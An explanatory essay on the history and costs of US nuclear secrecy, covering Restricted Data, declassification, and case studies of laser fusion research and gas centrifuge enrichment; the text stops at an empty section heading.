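# What nuclear secrecy cost science, safety and democratic accountability

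## How nuclear secrecy works and how its costs can be shown

Nuclear secrecy is the set of laws, rules and working habits that governments that build nuclear weapons use to keep knowledge about them from other governments and the public. The United States built its system during the Second World War, and Britain and Canada soon adopted the American guide to what could be released. The central tool of nuclear secrecy is classification, which legally restricts information to people whom the government has cleared and who need it for their work. Officials meant classification to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also hid results from scientists, dangers from workers and patients, and policy choices from voters.

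The main scholarly account is Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), which he wrote without a security clearance, partly from records he asked agencies to release. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Wilson's (2021) review of the book, describes Wellerstein's division of this history into periods. During the war, self-censorship by scientists gave way to military control. In the early Cold War, officials tried to separate dangerous weapons knowledge from safe civilian knowledge. Since the 1960s, companies and activists have pushed against that boundary.

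### From self-censorship to statute

Physicists imposed the first restrictions on themselves. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and by February Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. The attempt failed in 1939, partly because of poor communication with the French group. *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist's technical history of the American rules, describes how it succeeded a year later. From June 1940 a committee of scientists reviewed papers on fission before publication, circulated the sensitive ones among a few researchers, and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit for a discovery.

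The Army took over the bomb work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, and its commander, General Leslie Groves, enforced a strict "need to know" rule that gave people only as much information as their jobs required. Many scientists complained about it. Quist traces the rule to a committee of senior civilian scientists, though people have often assumed that the military invented it. The committee adopted it in 1940 to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, another review of Wellerstein's book, repeats his guess that perhaps one in a hundred of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon.

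In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that left basic nuclear science open and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. In early 1946, while they were working on the bill, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress moved towards tight control. Wilson, following Wellerstein, suggests that without the leak the category Congress finally wrote into law might never have existed.

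### Restricted Data

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the bomb programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created a category of information called Restricted Data. This covered "all data" on making and using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power. A contractor could not let anyone see such data until the FBI had investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had judged the access safe. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it.

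Most other government secrets, such as war plans and intelligence reports, come under executive orders, which presidents issue and replace. Such information becomes secret only when an authorised official decides that it fits the order's definition. Restricted Data needs no such decision. On the usual reading of the Act, a fact about bomb design is secret from the moment somebody works it out, whether that person is a weapons designer or an amateur physicist, and officials can decide only whether to declassify it. The government relied on this "born secret" doctrine in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

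Congress rewrote the law in 1954, when President Eisenhower wanted American industry and friendly governments to share in civilian nuclear power. It hardly changed the definition of Restricted Data but replaced the test for releasing it. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could publish information only if doing so would not "adversely affect" the common defence, which one of its own directors of classification thought was hard to conclude about anything. Since 1954 officials have had to ask whether publication carries "undue risk", wording that remains in the U.S. Code's section on *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. The AEC opened most civilian reactor technology from April 1955. Congress also created a middle category, Formerly Restricted Data, for facts about the military use of weapons that troops may handle under ordinary military clearances. Despite its name, this information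 is still secret. The AEC lasted until 1975, and the Department of Energy (DOE) inherited its weapons plants and their secrets in 1977.

### Guides, declassification and requests for records

People inside the system usually work from classification guides, which list what is secret and at what level, and rarely from the Act itself. Groves ordered the first guide in 1946 on the advice of seven scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman. Each reviewer received only the parts for his own field, because the whole guide would have revealed the shape of the project. By the mid-1990s, Quist reports, DOE had about 50 guides at headquarters and some 800 local ones. The people who write them are often those an outsider would choose. For example, physicists from universities and weapons laboratories wrote the laser fusion guide together and argued over what the field needed to discuss openly.

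Declassification, the official removal of secrecy, happens at two levels. A change in a classification guide frees a topic, but the documents on that topic stay classified until somebody reviews them, and DOE's normal rule requires two reviews. In the 1970s the AEC tried to speed up the process by using only one. At the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 each per day, and declassified 234,315 of them. In 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a report with significant weapon design information in the open section of the laboratory's library. Congress's auditors later concluded that the reviewers had wrongly released 6 per cent of the documents they declassified at Los Alamos in 1973, and DOE put some 1.4 million documents from the wider programme back under protection. Officials who keep too much secret rarely face that kind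 of embarrassment.

Outsiders can speed up the release of records a little through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request federal records. Of its nine exemptions, the first covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, and the third covers information protected by another statute, including Restricted Data. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a proper classification decision was enough to justify withholding a record. Congress amended the law the next year to let judges inspect documents privately and to require agencies to justify withholding them. Judges have used this power sparingly. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a survey written in 2002, by 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a ruling that rejected an agency's claim of secrecy, and the one clear exception since then, in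 1995, concerned the FBI.

In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein described what it is like to request secret records. Some stay secret because a classification guide requires it, and others because nobody has read them yet, in which case a request can help. An agency once sent him two copies of the same guide that different censors had cut differently, and by combining them he could sometimes read the whole text. Most of the cuts hid dull details, such as the width of a nozzle. The backlog of unread records matters more than the censors' cuts when measuring what secrecy cost. Evidence is richest where someone requested records, or where a lawsuit or official inquiry forced a search.

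### The case for secrecy

In 1946 many politicians believed that other countries could build a bomb only if American secrets leaked. The people who ran the secrecy system usually claimed less. In 1997 a DOE review group stated the official position that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a first nuclear weapon, though it can add significantly to the cost and time of more advanced ones. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the wartime project, similarly thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secret but that the design of the hydrogen bomb did.

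The best early example of a useful secret is a measurement American scientists made in 1940 of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction, and they withheld the paper. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned from graphite to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist argues that the American figures might have changed the course of the German programme. This is persuasive, because the paper would have corrected the German error. It is much less certain that a corrected programme would have produced a bomb before the war ended.

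Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC in the 1950s, also defended secrecy by observing that a released secret cannot be taken back, whereas an official who keeps a secret this year can still publish it next year. Because the gain from any single release tends to be small and the worst imaginable result large, officials who decide case by case favour caution. Wellerstein called this reasoning "not bad logic" in substance, and he granted that secrecy might be justified if it added enough time or expense to a weapons programme for diplomacy to work. But he found that claim hard to support with evidence, because states need much more than documents, including uranium, factories and tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot write down.

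Defenders of secrecy knew it involved a trade-off. In 1950 the AEC judged borderline information by whether its release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. Groves told the Senate in 1946 that compartmentalisation reduced a scientist's "ability to do his best work", but that military security mattered more. Tolman's committee thought close control sensible if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty.

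### Three costs

The cost Groves had in mind was slowed or duplicated research. Scientists who cannot see a result have to produce it again, or they try an approach that others have already found does not work. Few qualified reviewers can check secret work, and researchers in neighbouring fields never learn of methods they could have used. Quist records at least one instance in which the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization caused a significant delay. Duplication counts as a cost only when it falls on a country's own scientists or its allies, because the policy was meant to make rivals repeat the work.

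Secrecy can also hide hazards from the people exposed to them, who then cannot refuse exposure, protect themselves, see a doctor or claim compensation. By one account, which Quist treats as an allegation, wartime compartmentalization nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers had to understand the hazards of uranium to handle it safely. The harm can continue after the secrecy ends if records are missing. The *ACHRE Report*, which gives the findings of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (1994–1995), criticized agencies for often failing to create and keep records from which exposed people could later learn what had happened to them. The committee also wrote, in a passage reprinted in the American Institute of Physics's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), that the radiation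 had probably done less damage than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public.

Finally, secrecy lets decisions escape scrutiny. By Groves's count, officials had formally told seven members of Congress about the bomb, and Harry Truman learned of it only on becoming president. Congress tried to fix this in the 1946 Act by creating a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, eighteen members from both houses whom the AEC had to keep "fully and currently informed". But the committee refused to accept classified information in 1947, and its chairman did not ask for access until 1949. The public had even less information. Wellerstein thinks that secrecy contributed to the huge American stockpile of the Cold War, because even scholars assumed that they knew too little to argue about it. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how a debate that never took place would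 have gone.

### The problem of proof

Each of these costs is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without secrecy, and nobody can observe the second. Harm during the Cold War also had many other causes. Officials were in a hurry, medical ethics were lax, and plant managers had production targets to meet. Private companies with no power to classify anything have concealed dangers too.

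Even people assessing the costs of secrecy at the same time could disagree. In the AEC's early years, a committee of businessmen under James W. Parker, the president of the Detroit Edison Company, told the agency in findings that Time called "a blast" that industry could not help it until it shared far more. A working group of engineers and business journalists then reviewed secret patent files and the technology of one enrichment method. *AEC Group Reports* (Physics Today, 1951) gave the group's conclusion that it had found no "huge amount" of secret information of value to industry. Both findings can be true. Companies without access to secret information may well overestimate how much of it is useful, and the secrecy may still keep them away. But the working group had reviewed only two areas, and after several years of declassification.

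Three tests help to separate the effects of secrecy from other influences. The first is whether rivals already had the information. If they did, secrecy did not delay them, and any harm it did was needless. In the spring of 1939, groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union found within weeks of one another that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, so silence from any one of them would have achieved little. The answer can vary by rival and date, since what Moscow knew in 1950 might still have been news to a smaller state in 1980. A rival may also have only part of what it needs. Soviet scientists had stolen bomb data supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but Wellerstein says they still had to do their own work and used the data to check and steer it.

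Another test is whether officials wrote down a reason other than security. In 1947 the AEC decided to keep wartime experiments on people secret. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes the memo, which gave the reasons as "adverse effect on public opinion" and possible "legal suits". ACHRE found that public relations also motivated later secrecy, including some cases where it could find no security reason in the files or from surviving participants. A written motive is strong evidence, though more of intent than of effect. Motives can also be mixed, since an official who feared that bad publicity would end weapons tests may sincerely have seen that as a danger to the nation.

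Another test of secrecy's effects is whether anything changed after disclosure. In April 1991 the *New York Times* revealed a secret nuclear rocket programme called Timberwind. The government soon declassified it and then cancelled it, as Steven Aftergood recalled in a review of Wellerstein's book for the Federation of American Scientists. This suggests that secrecy had kept the programme alive, although the Cold War was ending in the same months and many weapons projects ended with it. Larger disclosures came between 1993 and 1997, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a full list of American nuclear tests, inventories of bomb material and most of the secret research on laser fusion. Aftergood, who saw this up close, regards it as the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945, but agrees with Wellerstein that its lasting effect was limited. Where practices stayed the same after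 disclosure, secrecy was probably not the main reason they had persisted.

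## Laser fusion research under classification

Inertial confinement fusion (ICF) produces fusion energy by compressing a small capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. Researchers hope to generate electricity this way. Because the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, the US government kept large parts of the field secret until December 1993. By then scientists in Japan and Europe were publishing similar work, so ICF is a good case for studying the slowed and duplicated research that Groves had accepted for the sake of security. ICF has also proved extremely difficult, which makes it hard to tell how much of the delay secrecy caused.

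### How inertial confinement fusion works

The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. *Progress Toward Ignition and Burn Propagation in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Lindl, McCrory and Campbell, 1992) explains that the fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees and stay together long enough for a useful share of it to react. In a magnetic fusion reactor, magnets hold a very thin plasma, or electrically charged gas, for about a second. In inertial confinement fusion, only the fuel capsule's own inertia holds it together, for less than a ten-billionth of a second, so the fuel must be around a hundred billion times denser.

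The fraction of the fuel that burns is roughly ρr / (ρr + 6), where ρ is the density of the compressed fuel in grams per cubic centimetre and r is its radius in centimetres. Burning a third of it therefore requires a ρr of about 3. Denser fuel reaches that value at a smaller radius, and the mass needed falls with the square of the density. *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion* (Lindl, 1995) gives a mass of more than 2.5 kilograms for fuel at ordinary liquid density, which would explode with the force of about 70,000 tonnes of TNT. At 400 grams per cubic centimetre, 5 milligrams is enough, and a reaction chamber could easily contain the explosion. Five or six such explosions a second would drive a one-gigawatt power station.

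The laser heats the capsule's outer layer, which boils away, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. Heating all 5 milligrams of fuel to fusion temperatures would take a laser pulse of about 60 megajoules, which Lindl thought was close to the limit of what anyone could consider for a laboratory. Designers therefore try to heat only about 2 per cent of the fuel, in a central "hot spot", and let the burn spread into the cold fuel around it. This cuts the laser energy needed to about 2.5 megajoules. The inward motion has to be uniform to about 1 per cent, because a lopsided capsule mixes its hot and cold fuel and may fail to ignite.

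Laser beams can drive the capsule in two ways. In direct drive, they strike the capsule itself. In indirect drive, they enter a small enclosure of gold or another heavy metal, called a hohlraum, usually through a hole at each end. The walls absorb the light and give off X-rays, which compress the capsule. Indirect drive loses energy in converting light to X-rays, but it tolerates less uniform beams and produces a more stable implosion. Its main weakness is that the plasma filling the hohlraum can scatter the beams.

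The hohlraum was the most sensitive part of the subject. In 1951 the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed a hydrogen bomb in which X-rays from an exploding atomic bomb compress a separate stage of fusion fuel. Indirect drive uses the same principle on a tiny scale, with a laser in place of the atomic bomb. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) explained that the government ran ICF as part of the weapons programme because the basic physics of heating, compressing and burning a capsule is the same as in a weapon. In 1989, about a fifth of the experiments on the country's largest fusion laser concerned weapons physics.

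### Nuckolls and KMS Fusion

In 1957 a superior asked John Nuckolls, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, to help work out whether a power station could run on half-megaton hydrogen bombs exploded in a steam-filled cavity inside a mountain. The scheme seemed to offer no economic advantage over other nuclear power, so he looked for ways to shrink the explosion and get rid of the atomic bomb that started it. In his memoir *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, Nuckolls (2007) recalls using the latest weapons codes in June 1960 to calculate that X-rays could ignite a milligram of fuel. Theodore Maiman announced the first working laser the following month. By September 1961 Nuckolls was proposing a laser-driven "thermonuclear engine" to Livermore's director.

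He set out these ideas in classified memos, so no university scientist could build on them. The people who could read them also did little with them. Livermore's weapons designers regarded the work as science fiction and nicknamed the memos "Nuckolls' Nickel Novels". The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, and the laboratory concentrated on responding. But in 1962 it started a laser fusion programme under the physicist Ray Kidder, mainly for its possible uses in weapons research. Nuckolls spent most of the next several years on other explosives while he waited for better lasers. Secrecy probably did little harm in those years, at least inside the laboratory.

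By the later 1960s, other scientists were having similar ideas. Daiber, Hertzberg and Wittliff, who worked outside the weapons laboratories, proposed laser-driven implosions in 1966, and in 1968 a Soviet group under Nikolai Basov detected neutrons from fuel it had heated with a laser. In 1969 Moshe Lubin of the University of Rochester and John Dawson of Princeton visited Livermore for classified discussions, each with his own design. Neither design compressed the fuel to high density, which Nuckolls had recognised as essential eight years earlier. Nuckolls briefly mentioned his calculations to them. This is fairly direct evidence that secrecy harmed research, since two capable academics had spent time on designs that a published paper could have helped them improve.

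In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, presented classified calculations on the laser implosion of hollow fuel spheres at an AEC meeting. He proposed that the agency explore commercial power, but Kidder did not support him. Brueckner and Kip Siegel then formed a private company, KMS Fusion, and applied to the AEC for money.

The AEC's rules already covered what the company wanted to do. In July 1970, the AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) classed calculations and experiments on using lasers to implode material to high compression as Secret Restricted Data. The AEC's *Laser Classification Panel Information Meeting* (1970), a note the commission's secretary circulated that November, made clear that this applied to every American citizen as well as to researchers with government funding. Officials would have to tell people that their own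 work might be secret. The AEC was applying the born secret doctrine nine years before the government tried to enforce it against a magazine.

The commissioners were uneasy about the effect on universities. The note recorded that they wanted to give academics as much freedom as national security allowed, and they ordered a review of the guide. The AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-36* (1970), issued in December, revised the rule to define high compression as tenfold or greater. The new rule was clearer but freed very little research. Nuckolls's designs relied on compressing fuel about a thousandfold, so any approach likely to produce power remained classified.

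### The partial opening of 1972

Nuckolls proposed in 1970 that the AEC release one of his designs, a bare drop of liquid fuel that laser beams would strike directly. He told its classification committee that the design used no hohlraum, revealed nothing about weapons, and needed no secret manufacturing technique because an eye-dropper could make the drop. The AEC approved most of the proposal. Alex Wellerstein gives Brueckner more of the credit. Nagle's *How Cold War secrecy helped fuel the latest fusion energy breakthrough* reports Wellerstein's view that the declassification followed from patents Brueckner had begun filing on an optimistic version of laser fusion. The accounts are compatible, because Brueckner's patents could have pushed officials to act, and Nuckolls's bare drop was something they could release without much risk.

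Nuckolls and three colleagues presented the released work at a conference in Montreal in May 1972. A Soviet delegation led by Basov described capsules with thin, dense shells, similar to those Nuckolls had calculated in 1960. The Soviet scientists had evidently reached that stage without American help. After the meeting the AEC also declassified the idea of starting the burn in a central hot spot, and the Livermore group published its theory in *Nature* in September. Nuckolls calls the conference the start of a "great awakening" among scientists.

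The release covered direct drive, but the hohlraum stayed secret. Researchers without clearances could therefore openly study only one of the two main approaches, and by 1976 Livermore had decided that the other was more promising. KMS Fusion, an outside company, still produced neutrons from laser implosions in 1974, a year before Livermore began its own series of such experiments. But its low-density capsules could not lead to high energy output, as Livermore's codes had correctly predicted. Nagle writes that the company fell apart after achieving less than Brueckner had promised. By 1990 it survived only as a maker of fuel targets for the government's programme.

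Livermore carried out the first successful indirect-drive experiments with a laser between March and May 1976. Shortly afterwards a Soviet scientist, Leonid Rudakov, visited the laboratory and described his own idea for an indirect-drive target, which would use pulses of electrical power instead of a laser. His hosts could not tell him that they had been calculating such targets since 1960 or that they had just made one work. Secrecy could not keep the idea from the Soviet Union, because Rudakov already had it. It did keep him from learning that the idea worked, and such news can help a rival scientist win funding. This was a real benefit of secrecy, but a smaller one than the rule was meant to provide.

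### Foreign results and the release of 1993

By the early 1990s researchers in Japan, Germany, Britain and China had reported experiments on cavities filled with X-rays. France and Russia also had lasers that could drive them. American scientists usually published the results of their experiments but could not give the dimensions and other details of the fuel pellets, which made the results hard to check or repeat. Japanese groups had been publishing such details for years.

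*Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*, a fusion newsletter of January 1994, reported that American researchers could not discuss pellet design with foreign colleagues or with fellow Americans who lacked a special clearance. It said that DOE had on several occasions forbidden its scientists to attend international conferences, and that those who did go had "many awkward experiences". In its view, the loss of open exchange had also weakened the stimulus to research. The newsletter represented the fusion community and had campaigned on the issue, so that judgement is partisan, but the travel bans and the Japanese publications are factual claims that DOE could easily have denied.

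The Academy's committee had concluded in 1990 that the rules were excessive. Lindl and colleagues report that it recommended a review and further declassification of target physics. DOE took more than three years to complete the review. According to the newsletter, the department's own classification officials had been willing to relax the rules for years, but State Department non-proliferation officials resisted, and a National Security Council staff member held up the decision for the final year. A DOE spokesperson called it the most contentious and resource-consuming classification issue since the programme began. The officials disagreed about whether the information would help someone build a hydrogen bomb. Nothing in this account suggests that they were hiding something embarrassing, as officials were in some of the human radiation experiments.

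Hazel O'Leary's department announced the release on 7 December 1993. It covered most aspects of pellet design, and the department said that the classified share of ICF research would fall from 70 per cent to 20 per cent. Steve Dean, the president of Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion research, called the first figure a "gross exaggeration" and thought the extent of the release was overstated too. The National Academies, in a review of DOE's secrecy rules, later agreed with the department that officials had declassified most ICF information. Since Dean disputed both claims, neither percentage is a good measure of how much secrecy there had been.

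Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that DOE, in explaining the change, noted that researchers abroad were publishing work that in many cases duplicated earlier American results. This is the strongest evidence of waste in the ICF record because it comes from the agency that kept the secrets. Many of the people who repeated the work were in Japan and Germany, both American allies, so the duplication counts as a loss. American scientists also lost credit for discoveries, while secrecy no longer protected much.

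Nobody seems to have estimated what secrecy cost laser fusion research. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which consultants completed in July 1992, observed that the department needed a formal process for estimating the direct and indirect costs of secrecy when it considered releasing information. Without one, officials had to rely on impressions when they weighed the risk of proliferation against the loss to science.

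### Did secrecy delay ignition?

Scientists at Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved ignition in December 2022, when a capsule inside a hohlraum released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target. That was 62 years after Nuckolls's first successful calculation. Lindl's history explains most of the wait better than secrecy does.

In their 1972 paper, Nuckolls and his colleagues predicted that a laser of about one kilojoule could produce more fusion energy than it supplied, and that about one megajoule would give a large energy gain. Lindl writes that by 1995 the estimate for large gain had barely changed, but the energy needed for ignition had risen about a thousandfold, to roughly a megajoule. Small lasers had looked sufficient only because the early designs assumed very fast implosions. The required energy falls with about the fifth power of the capsule's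 implosion speed, so an implosion four times faster needs about a thousandth of the energy.

Two physical problems ruled out those speeds. Ripples on the surface of a collapsing capsule grow and tear it apart, and they grew much faster than the 1972 paper had assumed. Experiments also showed that laser light caused instabilities in the plasma above about 10¹⁴ to a few times 10¹⁵ watts per square centimetre, depending on the wavelength, but the early estimates needed intensities close to 10¹⁷. In the Shiva laser experiments at Livermore in the late 1970s, up to half of the absorbed energy went into fast electrons, which heated the fuel too early and made it hard to compress.

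The solution was to use light of a shorter wavelength. Shiva's successor, Nova, was built with 10 beams instead of the planned 20 to pay for the conversion. It could deliver about 30 to 40 kilojoules when it became fully operational in the mid-1980s. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), no existing machine could ignite the capsules then available. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) was to have 192 beams and deliver 1.8 megajoules, at an estimated cost of $1.148 billion. It reached ignition more than a decade later than Livermore had expected.

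Most of the classification rules were lifted in 1993, 29 years before the American programme achieved ignition, so they can hardly explain the delay after that. None of the foreign programmes that published more freely achieved ignition first. Japan's main laser delivered about 10 kilojoules, a small fraction of the energy ignition required. Limited funding also held back the American programme. The Academy's committee noted in 1990 that Congress and DOE had spent about $2.5 billion on ICF over 27 years but had recently funded it well below the level an earlier review had recommended.

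A more serious argument against secrecy is that wider criticism might have exposed the optimistic estimates sooner. The evidence for this is mixed. In 1971, William Kruer and Dawson published a paper on laser-driven plasma instabilities that, by Nuckolls's account, revealed serious problems for target designers. Inside Livermore, Kidder urged caution for similar reasons, and Teller at first agreed with him. The laboratory knew about the danger but built a large laser anyway, because its leaders thought they would learn faster from experiments than from further study. Nuckolls also recalls that his group began publishing most of its work in the 1970s and faced hard questions from leading physicists at Caltech and Cornell.

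Outsiders contributed where classification rules allowed it. The University of Rochester devised the efficient method of shortening the wavelength that rescued indirect drive, and researchers in the United States and Japan invented ways to smooth laser beams. Outsiders might well have helped with the hohlraum too if they could have worked on it openly. Secrecy probably left indirect drive with fewer ideas and weaker checking, and may have delayed understanding of it by some years. It is unlikely to have changed the date of ignition by much, since nobody had a big enough laser until NIF.

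### What stayed secret, and today's fusion companies

The 1993 release left out LASNEX, the computer code that American scientists used to design targets and interpret experiments. It also left out a series of underground tests, called Halite at Livermore and Centurion at Los Alamos. Between 1978 and 1988, these tests used radiation from nuclear explosions in Nevada to implode fuel capsules at higher energies than any laser could supply. Lindl and colleagues wrote that the tests had settled the fundamental questions about whether high energy gain was feasible, and the Academy's committee cited them among its reasons for thinking ignition was within reach. In 2007 Nuckolls said that the detailed results of the tests and of a similar Soviet programme were still classified.

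The secrecy of the test results made it harder for outsiders to judge the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a billion-dollar project. Nuckolls argued that the United States would obviously not be building NIF if the results were inconsistent with ignition. That is reasonable up to a point, but accepting it means trusting the people who wanted the laser. Publishing the results might still not have prevented the over-optimism about NIF's schedule. The underground tests used X-rays from a bomb, so they could reveal little about how laser light behaves inside a hohlraum, which had been the main obstacle on Shiva.

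The private companies working on laser fusion in 2025 and 2026 are in a far better position than KMS Fusion was in 1970. They can read detailed descriptions of hohlraums and capsules, and they know from NIF that ignition works with a laser of about two megajoules. But a power station needs much more than ignition. Lindl estimated that each capsule would have to release 30 to 100 times the laser energy it received, or more, and planners in 1997 expected only about 6 times from NIF. The Halite tests were partly meant to determine, if possible, how much energy a capsule needs to ignite, which affects how large and expensive a company's laser must be. Unless DOE has released those results since Nuckolls wrote, a company without cleared staff has to choose its design without them, and possibly without LASNEX.

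Under the born secret doctrine, a company could also discover something it may not publish or show to a foreign investor. These concerns follow from the rules, not from any documented loss to a particular firm. The missing test data could matter a good deal to a company planning to use indirect drive, and probably less to one using direct drive, which universities have studied openly since 1972.

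## Gas centrifuges and laser enrichment

The gas centrifuge, which can make fuel for power stations, separates the isotopes of uranium by spinning them. It uses about a tenth as much electricity as the method the United States relied on. In 1960, ten years before the AEC classified private work on laser fusion, American officials made their centrifuge research secret and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. The Europeans went on to build an industry on the centrifuge, while the United States kept its older plants running for another half century.

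### How isotopes are separated

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Most power reactors of the 1970s needed fuel with 2 to 4 per cent, and a bomb needs far more. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants use the small difference in their mass to separate them. Operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed.

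In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they hit the barrier more often and a few more of them get through. One pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043, where 352 and 349 are the masses of the two kinds of molecule. Even in the ideal case, it takes about 350 passes to raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 3 per cent. The gas loses pressure at every barrier, and recompressing it each time uses enormous amounts of power.

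A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder in which the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving more of the lighter ones near the centre. The early machines raised the ratio of lighter to heavier molecules by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 in one pass, so about 11 passes could achieve the same enrichment as 350 passes of gaseous diffusion. Each machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs many of them side by side, but it doesn't have to keep recompressing huge volumes of gas.

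In *Supplying enriched uranium* (August 1973), Abajian and Fishman put a centrifuge plant's power use at 10 to 15 per cent of that of a gaseous diffusion plant with similar output. Electricity made up 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of enrichment by gaseous diffusion, and the three American diffusion plants needed 6,000 megawatts at full capacity, enough for the state of Minnesota. Vincent Abajian had a commercial interest in the comparison as chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, which developed centrifuge parts for the AEC, but the comparison is consistent with the physics.

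### The agreement of 1960

The Manhattan Project tested centrifuges, but Groves stopped the work, partly because the machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union pursued the technology, using captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, helped develop a short, light centrifuge that stood on its base like a spinning top. The Soviets released him in 1956, and from 1958 to 1960 he recreated the machine at the University of Virginia in an unclassified project for the AEC. According to Abajian and Fishman, his 1960 report was the last unclassified publication on centrifuge technology in the United States.

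By then AEC officials were alarmed. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, which concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant. Such a plant would need about four megawatts of power and a modest building. The study estimated that even a country with little industry could use centrifuges to get a weapon in about eight years with help from a more advanced country. Centrifuges attracted electricity companies because they used little power, which would also make them easy to hide.

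Classifying American research would achieve little if other countries published theirs. In December 1959 the AEC's director of classification, Charles Marshall, wrote in a memo now at the National Security Archive that West Germany and the Netherlands were known to "equal or excel" the American state of the art. He was especially worried that China might buy a working plant on the open market.

Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, reconstructs the diplomacy that followed. In March 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter raised the matter with the West German foreign minister. Karl Carstens, a senior German official, feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which West Germany had promised not to have. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that secrecy could hold back the technology and that German industry might see the secrecy as a way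 to protect America's monopoly on reactor fuel.

An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July. German officials were more receptive than Washington had expected, the Dutch agreed that secrecy was necessary, and the British had already classified their own research. The decisions depended on one another, since under German law Bonn could not classify research that the British or Dutch left open. In August the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* printed an account of the confidential talks. A furious German diplomat said that if this was what the Americans called classification, his government might be better off without it. Bonn still announced in October that it would classify its research, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. The four governments never wrote down the understanding, which became known as the "gentlemen's agreement".

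Few of the people involved expected secrecy to achieve much. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, told Congress's Joint Committee that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but that it was "worth trying". The basic theory and the designs of early machines were already public, so officials wanted to hide improvements and practical know-how. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if it knew something of the American work. This was a contractor's guess, but it implied that secrecy could delay such a country by about three years. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole the technology from the Netherlands.

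### Private companies and the AEC

In June 1960 McCone told Herter that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge without classification. General Electric had told the AEC that within five years the country could have a plant producing uranium at competitive prices. But according to Abajian and Fishman, the AEC cited national security to prohibit private involvement in enrichment technology until about 1971. It kept the research and the plants in government hands, with a few contractors doing the work.

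Burr reports that an AEC task force counted at most about 600 people who had held centrifuge clearances by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and about half a million for nuclear weapons. The AEC restricted its own engineers' access to an immature technology more tightly than access to bomb design. The task force nevertheless recommended keeping the restrictions, because the government's latest machines could help more countries get the bomb sooner.

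Secrecy may also have driven Zippe away from the American programme. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reposted press article, says that American officials asked him to join their secret programme and change his citizenship. He resisted because the proposal reminded him of his years in the Soviet Union and because he wanted to make fuel for power stations. He returned to Europe in 1960 and worked in industry, mainly in West Germany. He might have done so even without the secrecy, since he wanted to do civilian work.

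The AEC finally gave seven companies access to its classified research on both processes, including General Electric, Exxon Nuclear and Westinghouse. It kept a close watch on everyone else. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1972 notice told "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the AEC once they had demonstrated a process, so that officials could tell them what was classified.

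### Europe's centrifuges and America's old plants

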